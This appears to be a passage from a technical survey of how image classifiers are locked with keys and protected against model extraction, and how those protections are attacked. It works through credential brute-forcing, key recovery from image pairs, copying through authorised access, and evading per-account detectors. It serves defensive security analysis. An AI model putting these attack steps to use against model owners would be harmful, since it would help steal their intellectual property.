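The brackets mean "round down". If *y* is 0.80, multiplying by 64 gives 51.2, which rounds down to 51. Because 51 is odd, the bit is 1. Lowering *y* to 0.79 gives 50.56, which rounds down to 50, so the bit becomes 0. An authorised user's program makes tiny random changes to the pixels until all 32 bits match the key. It needs few tries because it can work on one small region of the image at a time. The program made 1,000 credentials in under two seconds.

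Such small changes are fragile. After JPEG compression at a quality setting of 60, the network accepted only 85.6% of authorised images, even though the program had spent 50 rounds preparing them for compression. Pei and colleagues also warn that the credential may not survive in networks that store numbers at low precision, which is common on small devices.

### Copying a classifier that gives wrong answers

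Pei and colleagues tried to copy a 92.54%-accurate CIFAR-10 classifier by training a new network on its confidences. Without the lock, the copies reached 42.88% accuracy with 1,000 queries and 85.24% with 50,000. The lock reduced these figures to 13.71% and 15.28%. Two defences that distort the confidences instead of locking the classifier left the copies at 46% and 48% after 50,000 queries.

The locked classifier was right on only 16.47% of images, so the copies did about as badly as their target. This supports Gao and colleagues' argument that an attacker who can only query a locked classifier learns the wrong answers. The lock also protected the training images. In the model inversion attack on the face classifier, the share of reconstructions that matched the right person fell from 82.71% to 4.17%.

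Both tests used standard attacks that treat the target's answers as correct. An attacker who knew about the lock would expect wrong answers and look for patterns in them. The noise is the same for every image, so adding it does not alone erase the difference between a cat and a dog, although later layers may do so. The attacker could send a few hundred labelled images and train a small network to predict the true class from the ten confidences. The locked classifier's confidences were not flat. They were about as spread out as an even split between four classes, so they could contain a usable pattern, but this does not prove that they do.

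The attacker could also search for one fixed change to the image that cancels the noise. The inversion attack used the answers to estimate which adjustments would raise a score, and the same technique could guide this search. Pei and colleagues tested neither approach.

LymphNode's fine-tuning test gives the attacker the weights and a tenth of the training data. After 50 passes over those images, accuracy without the credential reached 52.46%. A network with passport layers reached 54.89%, and two networks locked by backdoor training reached about 53%. These results are similar even though the locks are very different, which suggests that the training procedure, rather than the locks, limited accuracy. Chen and colleagues' attack on passport layers did far better with the same number of images, and a small network trained from random weights on a fifth as many images did almost as well as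 LymphNode's attacker. An attacker who has the weights would not need to fine-tune anyway, because LymphNode's noise is a stored constant and deleting the step that adds it would unlock the network.

### Guessing a 32-bit credential

An ordinary image should match all 32 bits by chance once in 2³² tries, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker sending 1,000 queries a second would take 50 days to make that many tries, and would have a 63% chance of at least one match. If a cloud service charged Google's lowest 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack would cost about $2.1 million.

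But LymphNode is for devices that attackers can query freely, and 50 days is not long for someone who owns the device. Pei and colleagues ran the protected ResNet-18 on a laptop's graphics processor at 5,875 images a second, and at that speed 4.3 billion queries would take only eight and a half days. Their small vision transformer ran at 16,023 images a second, which would cut the time to about three days.

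The figure of 2⁻³² is based on the assumptions that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the bits are independent. Pei and colleagues rely on experiments in an earlier paper for both. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so independence needs checking for each network. If the bits were equivalent to only 24 independent ones, a match would take about 17 million tries, or less than five hours at 1,000 a second.

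One matching image may be enough to unlock the classifier permanently. The attacker can tell that an image has matched because the classifier's answer suddenly changes. They can then change one pixel at a time and see which changes lock the classifier again. This takes a few thousand queries on a 32 by 32 image and shows which pixels the network checks. Copying those pixels onto another picture would give the first layer the same values in the same places, so the new picture should pass too.

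A longer credential would make guessing impractical with little extra computation. With 64 bits, finding a match at 1,000 queries a second would take more than 500 million years, and an authorised user's program would only have to prepare twice as many regions.

### Searching for a shuffle by query

An attacker can guess some keys by improving a guess step by step. MaungMaung and Kiya did this on stolen classifiers, changing the guessed key one swap at a time. Their search uses only the classifier's answers, so an attacker without the weights could run it against a service that accepts images the caller has already scrambled.

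For blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the key has 48 entries and one pass tries 1,128 swaps. The attacker can score each swap using only hard labels, which give the predicted class without probabilities. If they use 1,000 labelled images per swap, the pass takes 1,128,000 queries. These would cost $564 at Google's 2016 price, and a device that answers 1,000 queries a second would finish them in 19 minutes.

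The results should match those from the stolen copies, where the search nearly broke the encryption key but did little against shuffling. An attacker with 1,000 labelled images of everyday objects would usually do better to fine-tune public weights. The search is therefore worthwhile only if it finds nearly the whole key or if the public weights suit the task badly.

Larger blocks make the search much harder. With 4-by-4 blocks, one wrong swap in the correct key makes the model classify about 18 fewer images in 1,000 correctly. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, MaungMaung and Kiya measured a loss of only 0.31 points, or about three images in 1,000, which is easy to miss. The larger key also has 18,336 pairs of entries to try, so testing each swap once on 1,000 images takes 18.3 million queries. However, larger blocks reduce accuracy for the rightful user.

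The owner can prevent this search by applying the key inside the service, where callers cannot submit guesses. But then every caller gets the predictions that the classifier makes with the correct key.

### Copying through authorised access

Write *f* for the locked network, *t* for the keying step, *K* for the key and *x* for an ordinary image. An authorised user who sends *x* gets the answer *f*(*t*(*x*, *K*)). Since *K* stays the same, this is an ordinary function of *x*:

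*g*(*x*) = *f*(*t*(*x*, *K*))

The attacker keeps each plain image *x* with its answer and trains a copy on these pairs. The copy learns *g*, which takes plain images and needs no key.

A logistic regression with two inputs shows this. Suppose the key swaps the inputs, and the locked classifier multiplies the swapped inputs by −1 and 2 and adds 0.5. For the plain input (1, 0), the service computes −1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. For (0, 1) it gets −0.5, and for (0, 0) it gets 0.5. The attacker recovers these totals from the confidences and solves for the weights, getting 2 and −1 with a bias of 0.5. These are the stored weights in the opposite order, so the attacker now has a classifier that works on plain inputs, without ever learning that there was a key.

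The argument is the same for a deep network, although the copy is only approximate. With the correct key, a locked network still gives the attacker correct labels for most images. If a scheme uses a different valid key for each query, as Yan's does, the answers may vary slightly, but the attacker can send an image several times and take the most common answer. An eavesdropper who sees only keyed images and their answers can copy only *f*, and the copy still needs the key.

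No one appears to have published an experiment that copies a keyed image classifier through its authorised interface and compares the result with that for an unkeyed one. The claim that a key adds little protection here therefore rests on the argument above. That argument is strong because a scheme that gives authorised users nearly the same answers as an unprotected classifier also gives them nearly the same labels for training a copy.

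The closest test is by Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*. Their attacker buys a working chip that runs a network and uses the chip's answers to train another network. They point out that such an attacker does not need to find the key. In one experiment they locked the weights of a single layer, and the attacker's accuracy rose with the number of queries. They found no set of weights that was small enough to lock with little overhead and also withstood copying. But this test covers only small networks for digits, clothes and house numbers, and their other copying experiments use networks without a key.

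Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* that one hardware lock on a network's inputs offers no protection once an authorised user has unlocked the model. They assume that copying will happen and try to identify the device a copy came from by having each device add a small device-specific amount to every class score. On a 20-class image collection, copies trained on marked scores reached 70.83% accuracy and copies trained on unmarked scores reached 70.81%, so the marks did not hinder copying. This test does not show whether a key that locks the model would stop copying, because the device's key only marks the scores.

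Unlike the usual key scheme, *Safe Distillation Box* (2021) gives everyone similar predictions, but only someone with the key can use them to train a good copy. Without the key, the usual way of training on confidences produces a worse network than training from scratch. The scheme at least targets attackers who copy a classifier by sending queries. However, if the top-scoring classes stay correct, an attacker could ignore the confidences and train on those classes alone (hard labels). An authorised user can still copy the classifier, because the key is designed to allow it.

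### What one image reveals before and after keying

A customer whose device scrambles images can often see the same image before and after scrambling. The schemes by MaungMaung and Kiya shuffle every block of every image in the same way, so the customer can usually work out the shuffle from one such pair.

The example below uses two greyscale blocks of four numbers from one image.

| Block | Before | After |
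|---|---|---|
| First | 50, 50, 80, 90 | 50, 90, 50, 80 |
| Second | 20, 70, 30, 60 | 70, 60, 20, 30 |

In the first block, 80 moved from third place to fourth, and 90 moved from fourth to second. The two 50s are identical, so the attacker cannot tell which went where. The second block shows that the first number goes to third place and the second number to first. The key is therefore 3, 1, 4, 2, and the same key works on all other images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which is normally plenty to trace all 48 numbers in a block.

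An attacker who can choose the image can recover the key without relying on luck. Chang and Case (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, broke an earlier scheme that shuffles and inverts blocks in the same way. They prepare a helper image in which every number in a block is different and none is the inverse of another. If a block contains 10, 20, 30 and 40 and comes back as 235, 40, 10 and 225, the attacker can see that 235 is 255 − 20 and 225 is 255 − 30. This shows where each number went and which positions the key inverts. There are 128 usable values, so by their formula one helper image is enough for the 48 numbers in a 4-by-4 block, and two are enough for an 8-by-8 block.

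The 48! possible shuffles therefore give no protection against someone who can run the keying program once. Adding encryption to the shuffle doesn't help much, because each scrambled number still depends on only one original number. *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption for Privacy-preserving DNNs* (2022) describes a later scheme for vision transformers that also moves whole blocks around but still shuffles the pixels in all of its smaller blocks the same way.

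Using a different key for each image would stop an attacker from reusing a pair, but it can only protect privacy, not lock a classifier. Even for privacy, the evidence is mixed. *On the Security of Pixel-Based Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an attack restored images that shared a key but failed when each image had its own. A few months later, Chang and Case recovered recognisable objects from images with separate keys. For each pixel, they tried all 48 combinations of colour order and inversion and kept the result closest to the neighbouring pixel. *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) counts both the pixel-based and the block-based schemes as vulnerable to attackers who see only scrambled images.

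Three other approaches avoid the simple attack:

- Shuffling feature maps leaves no keyed image to observe, although someone who can read the device's memory could compare the signals on either side of the shuffle.
- Multiplying each block by a secret matrix mixes all its numbers. If a block has 48 numbers and each position has its own matrix, the attacker needs at least 48 pairs.
- A trigger that depends on the image's content is useless on another image. Xue and colleagues describe a test of such a scheme by Wu and colleagues, in which an attacker subtracted a plain image from its keyed version and added the difference to a new picture. Accuracy stayed low.

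The third approach makes reuse harder, but an attacker with many pairs may still be able to train a substitute. Chen and Wu showed this for their module, and Xu and colleagues showed it for their encoder.

LymphNode's credential also depends on the image. Pei and colleagues gave an attacker 500 pairs of plain and authorised images and tested two ways to forge the credential. One averaged the differences between the paired images and added the result to new images. The other trained a network to turn plain images into authorised ones. Both methods succeeded every time when the credential was a small fixed patch, but failed every time against LymphNode. The trained network's images looked right but did not reproduce the fine differences that decide each bit.

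Neither forgery used the attacker's knowledge of the scheme. The first convolutional layer computes each value from a small region of pixels, often 3 by 3. The pairs show where pixels changed, so the attacker could copy those regions from one authorised image onto the same places in another image. This would reproduce the authorised image's values, whereas the earlier attack produced new values because it added a difference to the new image's pixels. If the 32 bits came from eight 3-by-3 regions, the attacker would replace 72 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier could probably still recognise the image from the rest. Pei and colleagues did not test this attack.

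### Shared keys and colluding customers

A customer can give a key away, and no keyed scheme can distinguish the rightful user from someone else with the same key. Giving each customer a separate key can show who leaked one, however. Xue and colleagues list 17 schemes for controlling the use of a network, and nine of them do not distinguish one user from another.

*Deep Serial Number* (2020) gives each customer a separate network that works only with that customer's serial number. The owner first trains a private network and then uses it to train one for each customer, so 1,000 customers require 1,000 training runs. A customer who leaks both their network and its serial number lets others use that network, but the number does not work with any other customer's network.

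Wu and colleagues' scheme needs only one classifier. Each customer gets a different program, which adds the trigger to every image and hides the customer's identity in it. The owner can read that identity from images sent to an online service, but not when a thief runs the classifier on a private computer, because the owner never receives those images.

Giving each customer a separate key can weaken a scheme that has few possible keys. If a LymphNode device accepted 1,000 customers' credentials, a random image would be about 1,000 times as likely to match one. The expected number of tries would fall from 4.3 billion to 4.3 million, which would take 72 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. Pei and colleagues let the device's operator distribute keys to users but do not test a device with many valid keys.

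Customers can also collude. Xue and colleagues describe attacks in which several users combine their differently marked copies to build one without a mark. In a keyed scheme, colluders may be able to make new keys. In Yan's scheme, valid keys follow a hidden rule, and any weighted sum of valid keys follows it too. If the rule is that the third number equals twice the first minus the second, then (2, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1) are both valid keys. Doubling the first key and subtracting the second key gives (3, 5, 1), which is also valid but belongs to neither customer. If the secret table has eight rows, colluders with eight independent keys can work out every valid key.

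Averaging could also weaken the marks used by Lyu and colleagues. If one device adds 0.1 to a class score and another subtracts 0.1, an attacker who averages their answers removes that part of both marks. They tested whether marks survive further training, a move to new data and added noise, but none of those tests included an attacker with two devices. All the device identities in the experiments came from different parts of one chip's output, so the results do not show how well the method tells real devices apart.

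### Withdrawing a key

The owner of an online service can immediately stop accepting a leaked key. The server's account system then protects the classifier, as it would an unkeyed one.

A classifier on a customer's device is harder to control. A file that accepts a key today will go on accepting it, so the owner has to send out a new version with a new key, and a thief will keep the old version even if rightful customers delete it. Making the new version takes little work where the key can change without retraining, and replacing LymphNode's 32-bit key should take only a small update.

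Withdrawing a key does not disable a copy made through queries, because that copy never used one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an owner who traces a copy to a device should revoke its access, change its credentials and inspect the place where it runs. Those steps can prevent further copying, but they do not stop the existing copy from working.

### Which attackers the experiments include

Most evaluations measure only what happens when someone without the key uses the classifier. The table shows how some of them treat the three kinds of access.

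| Evaluation | Queries without the key | Copying through authorised access | Images before and after keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaungMaung and Kiya | Accuracy, and a key search on a stolen copy | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and Wu | Accuracy | Not tested | Tested with three amounts of data |
| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy | Not tested | Tested with up to 5,000 pairs |
| Yan | Accuracy | Not tested | Not tested |
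| Pei and colleagues | Accuracy, copying and inversion | Not tested | Tested with 500 pairs |
| Grailoo and colleagues | Not tested | One locked layer, and networks without a key | Not tested |

The gap in the middle column follows from how researchers define the attacker. Alam and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has the encrypted file and some data but has not paid for a licence. Their scheme serves paying customers, yet Lederer and colleagues count a customer who copies a pay-per-query service among the two main threats to a classifier's owner.

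The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could train the same network with and without a key, send both versions the same 10,000 plain images through authorised access, and train a copy on each version's outputs. If the two copies were equally accurate on plain images, the key did not protect against copying by authorised users.

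## What else slows down copying by query, and does a key add to it?

An owner can make copying by query slower or more expensive by returning less information, altering the answers, watching for suspicious accounts or limiting queries. No published test shows that these measures stop an attacker who sends realistic images and trains on only the top class returned for each. A secret key adds almost nothing to these measures on a hosted service, where a login already identifies the caller. On a customer's device, a key can help a little more, but mainly when protected hardware enforces its use.

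### Returning less information

An owner can round the confidences or return only hard labels. How much this hinders copying depends on how much the confidences reveal. In *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), the confidences revealed very little beyond the label. The top class had a confidence above 0.99999 on at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images, so rounding to two decimals would leave only the label for those images. Copies trained on 50,000 answers reached 81.44% accuracy from full confidences and 81.55% from labels alone. In Atli and colleagues' attack, described earlier, hiding the confidences lowered the copy's accuracy by about 35 points, but that attacker sent unrelated pictures, about which a classifier is probably less certain.

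Rounding looked more promising against cryptanalytic extraction, which recovers a model's weights from tiny changes in its output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) said that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break its attack. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding outputs to the nearest multiple of 2^−31, or about 5 × 10^−10, also broke the attack, with no visible downside for users.

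They then overcame the rounding by taking larger steps. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of input, a step of 10^−10 changes it by 3 × 10^−10. Rounding turns that change into either 0 or 4.7 × 10^−10, so the attacker measures a slope of 0 or 4.7 instead of 3. Over a step of 0.0001, the same rounding shifts the measured slope by less than 0.00001. Ito and colleagues showed that weights can also be recovered from label-only answers, although their attacks need billions of queries.

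Returning some wrong answers at random is also a weak defence if the service makes a new random choice for every query. Suppose a two-class service gives the wrong label 30% of the time. An attacker who sends an image 11 times and takes the majority answer is right about 92% of the time. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for one broad family of attacks, overcoming such noise multiplies the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor. An owner who alters answers should therefore give the same altered answer whenever the same image is sent again.

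### Making neurons alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against cryptanalytic extraction. It changes how the owner trains the network, by adding a penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer:

loss = task error + λ × (sum of squared differences between paired neurons' weights)

The attack needs to observe each neuron switching on separately. If neurons with weights (1, 2) and (1, 3) switch on together and contribute equally, the attacker sees only their sum, (2, 5), whose ratio of 2.5 matches neither neuron's ratio (2 and 3). Kurian and Aysu report that the attack failed on protected networks but succeeded on unprotected ones within 14 minutes to 4 hours. The protection changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

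Their argument fails in the extreme case where two neurons are identical. If both have weights (1, 2), the weights add up to (2, 4), which still has the right ratio, and the attacker can replace both with a single neuron.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that similar neurons rarely switched together. They made almost 1.6 million probes of six protected networks at each of several step sizes, and at the three smallest sizes no two first-layer neurons switched in the same probe. The original attack failed later, when sorting its measurements by neuron, because it treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about ten of 784 weights matched in proportion. Similar neurons pass that test easily.

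When Wu and colleagues compared all the weights and the bias instead, the share of first-layer neurons recovered rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with errors of at most about two parts in ten million. The result covers only the first layer of small digit classifiers, but that is the layer the defence is supposed to protect. Aysu had expected something like this, saying in his university's announcement of the defence (NC State, 2025) that people eventually find a way around security measures.

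Even an unbroken version would not hinder an attacker who trains a copy, because the protected network still gives useful answers.

### Altering the confidences

Ullah and Khojasteh propose a break-even test for defences that alter answers. A defence should reduce the accuracy of the attacker's copy more than it reduces the accuracy of the answers users receive. If both fall by one point, the owner could have got the same result by deploying a less accurate classifier.

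One defence starts from antidistillation sampling, a method developed for language models. The owner trains a small network to stand in for the attacker's copy and uses it to estimate which wrong classes would harm a copy most if the service reported more confidence in them. The service then raises the confidence it reports for those classes. On CIFAR-100, one setting lowered the copy's accuracy by 5.9 points and the users' accuracy by 12.2, so the copy lost 0.48 points for each point the users lost. The method changed the confidences just as strongly on images where the classifier was nearly undecided, so it often changed the winning class.

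ADS-C limits the push on each image so that the winning class never changes:

strength = smallest value of (lead over a rival − 0.05) / (rate at which that rival gains)

The calculation includes only rivals that gain on the winner, and the strength stays between zero and a maximum set by the owner. Suppose a classifier scores a picture 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for ship, which gives confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. For each unit of strength, cat gains 1 on dog and ship gains 6. The limits are (2 − 0.05)/1 = 1.95 for cat and (3 − 0.05)/6 = 0.49 for ship, so the service uses the smaller, 0.49. The confidences become 0.46 for dog, 0.10 for cat and 0.44 for ship. The user still gets "dog", but a copy trained on these confidences learns to rate the picture almost as likely to be a ship as a dog.

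The table gives results at the strongest setting in the main tests.

| Collection | Target | Copy from unaltered confidences | Copy from ADS-C confidences | Copy from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% | Not reported |

If the attacker trains on the confidences, ADS-C easily passes the break-even test and protects better than returning only labels. But ADS-C never changes the winning class, so it protects no better than returning only labels if the attacker discards the confidences. It can also mislead users who need the confidences. For example, a clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor might refer a case unnecessarily because ADS-C returned a confidence of 0.46 instead of 0.84.

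Ullah and Khojasteh also tried lifting the limit on a random 10% of images, which lets the winning class change for some of them. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the label-trained copy's accuracy to 38.5% and lowered accuracy for users by 6.4 points. They report a ratio of 1.35 on CIFAR-100 and 1.07 on CIFAR-10, so the defence does only just better than break-even against an attacker who adapts.

Sending the same image again does not help the attacker, since the service repeats its altered answer, but sending slightly different versions might. If changing one pixel led to a new random draw, the limit would be off for at least two of three versions only about 3% of the time. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test this, and they leave to future work attacks that estimate the alteration and subtract it.

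*QUEEN* (2024) alters answers to queries it treats as sensitive, and proves a limit on how closely any attacker can reconstruct the original confidence scores. This does not limit the accuracy of a copy, because an attacker may not need the original scores to train a good one.

### Watching each account

A service can return its classifier's real predictions to most accounts and false ones to accounts that look suspicious. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sends suspicious accounts random labels, so the defence also works against attackers who ignore confidence scores.

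The service stores the network's internal features for each account's most recent 16 or 32 images. It groups them by predicted class and compares each group with the training images of that class. For a single feature, the distance is:

distance = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose a feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the training images of cats. If an account's supposed cats have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 2² + 1² = 5. For a genuine customer with values of 5.2 and 1.1, it is 0.05. An account's score is its average distance over all classes, weighted by the number of images in each.

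In one test, an attacker sent 50,000 CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.11% to 12.42%. Against an attack that used generated images and hard labels, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 89.01% to 10.24%. Mei and colleagues say that users lost less than 0.1% accuracy in the worst case, but their table shows losses of 0.28 points on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

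The loss could be larger for customers whose pictures differ from the training images. When such customers sent images of CIFAR-10's classes from another collection, a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine queries also accepted 5.69% of the attacker's. The other 5% of genuine queries would get random labels. In an easier test, PRADA, an older detector that checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve, accepted 95.52% of the attacker's queries, compared with 0.03% for the new detector.

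Mei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and mixed genuine CIFAR-10 images with unrelated ones. With 5,000 genuine images, a copy trained on the mixture reached 27.46% accuracy, while a copy trained on the genuine images alone reached 70.48%. They count this as a success because adding unrelated images made the attack worse, but the result also suggests that an attacker would do better to send only the genuine images.

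The defence assumes that attackers have few such images. But Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber made their 89.43% copy with public CINIC-10 images of the same ten classes. Those queries would resemble the ones Mei and colleagues count as genuine customers' queries, so the detector might accept many of them.

An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. Each new account starts with a window full of the owner's training images, which prevents early false alarms but also hides the first few suspicious queries. If an account received eight honest answers before the detector reacted, an attacker would need 1,250 accounts to collect 10,000 answers. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect the cost of thousands of accounts to deter attackers. However, according to an Anthropic disclosure cited by Ullah and Khojasteh, one campaign against the language model Claude used about 24,000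 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

### What watching queries cannot guarantee

Some attackers could disguise their queries so well that no practical detector would recognise them. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) studied how to learn a secret function through queries without revealing it to someone who sees all the queries and answers.

One example is a function that reports whether an odd number of certain switches are on. To test whether switch 3 is one of them, a learner can send a random setting of all the switches, then the same setting with switch 3 flipped. If the answers differ, the function depends on switch 3. An observer could notice that the two settings differ in only one place. A covert learner hides this connection with carefully chosen noise that only the learner can account for.

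Karchmer applied the idea to model extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). The paper proves that, for classifiers that a decision tree of manageable size can compute, no efficient defence that only watches queries can both let honest customers use the service freely and guarantee that attackers fail. The proof assumes that "learning parity with noise" is extremely hard. This is the problem of working out which switches are being counted from reports of whether the number turned on is odd or even, when some of the reports are wrong. Cryptographers widely believe it to be hard.

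The theorem rules out a general guarantee of detection, but it does not show that D-ADD or any other image detector fails, and a detector could still catch most real attackers. The theorem concerns small decision trees, not deep image classifiers, and its disguised queries are strings of bits that need not look like photographs. It also does not cover defences that alter answers for everyone, charge for queries or cap their number. In practice, an attacker with ordinary photographs of the right classes may not need any disguise.

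### Limits and prices

Query limits slow weight recovery much more than they slow training a copy. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need more than 14,000 years to send the 5.3 billion queries in Ito and colleagues' smaller attack. Sending 45,000 images to train a copy would take one account 45 days, or one day if split across 45 accounts.

Requiring more computation for each query has a similar weakness, because it slows honest customers too. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the caller's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. Making the puzzles harder for suspicious queries would spare most customers, but it would also spare an attacker whose images looked ordinary.

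### Secure enclaves

The defences so far rely on the owner controlling the computer that answers the queries. On a customer's device, a secure enclave (a sealed part of the processor) can give the owner some of that control. Before sending the weights, the owner's server requests a signed statement from the processor identifying the program running in the enclave. If it is the right program, the server sends the decryption key, and the weights stay encrypted outside the enclave.

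The enclave still has to answer queries, so the customer can train a copy from the answers. The owner could have the enclave count queries and stop at a limit, but the count must survive a restart, or the customer could reset it by restoring an old saved state.

Enclaves also leak through side channels such as timing, even when their memory is encrypted. Flaws in the processor can be worse. In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that read secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves, including keys that the processors used to sign their statements. Manufacturers can fix individual flaws, but a customer who owns the machine can keep looking for new ones.

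### Recognising a copy afterwards

If copying succeeds, the owner may still want to prove it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, compare the embeddings of two classifiers, which are the lists of numbers that an inner layer produces for each image. The owner adds random noise to the original's embeddings before deployment. The test then estimates how much information the suspect's embeddings share with the original's, and it identifies the suspect as a copy if the amount exceeds a threshold τ:

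τ = β × (1 − ρ × e^(−Qβ/(ηdV)))

Here β is the most information that any network can share with the noisy original, Q is the number of queries the attacker made, d is the length of an embedding, and V is the number of test images. The constants ρ and η lie between 0 and 1. If β is 7, ρ and η are 0.5, d is 2,000 and V is 1,000, the threshold is about 4.5 after 50,000 queries and 6.997 after a million.

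On CIFAR-10, the test perfectly separated copies from independently trained networks for all four network designs. Four older watermark and fingerprint methods scored between 41% and 80% on the same measure, where guessing gives 50%. The noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.70% to 94.67%, and a check took about 23 seconds.

Shen and colleagues call the method certified because they prove limits on its error rates. The chance of missing a copy is at most

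e^(−2V(I − τ)²/C²)

where I is the information the copy really shares and C is a constant that depends on how the test estimates it. This limit applies only if I is above τ, and the proof does not show that every copy meets that condition. An attacker who found a way to reduce the shared information could fall outside the guarantee. The main experiments cover two standard copying methods and no attacker who tries to evade the test.

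A large number of queries also weakens the guarantee. In the example with a million queries, the quantity I cannot exceed 7, so it is at most 0.003 above the threshold. If C is 1, the formula then gives an upper bound of 98% on the chance of missing the copy. The owner also has to know Q, which is difficult if the attacker used many accounts or a private device. The test also needs the suspect's embeddings, which a rival's online service would not normally reveal.

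### What a key adds

The owner of a hosted service can already identify callers by their logins and cancel a login at once. A key that customers apply to their images works like a second password, so it helps if someone steals the login but not the key. An ordinary second login factor would give the same protection without lowering the classifier's accuracy.

| Defence | What a key adds to a login on a hosted service | What a key adds on a device the owner does not control |
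|---|---|---|
| Returning less or altering answers | Nothing, since authorised answers reveal just as much | Nothing, if the attacker can read the scores before the program changes them |
| Making neurons alike | Nothing against an authorised caller | Little, since an attacker who can read the file does not need to recover the weights by query |
| Watching accounts | Nothing, since the login identifies the account | Separate keys can identify users, but the records need protected hardware |
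| Limits and prices | Nothing, since the service can count queries by login | Separate keys allow separate limits, if protected hardware does the counting |
| Secure enclave | Some protection if the enclave fails and the server's operator does not have the key | Some protection if the enclave fails but the key stays secret |
| Ownership check | Nothing, since login records show who sent the queries | Separate keys help to trace a user only if the device keeps reliable records |

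On a device, the value of a key depends on whether the attacker can extract the classifier's weights. If the hardware is secure, it can check an ordinary password before answering, so the classifier doesn't need a special lock. If the attacker extracts the weights, a password check is useless, but a lock built into the weights could still make them hard to use. A lock that the attacker can delete, such as LymphNode's noise, would not help.
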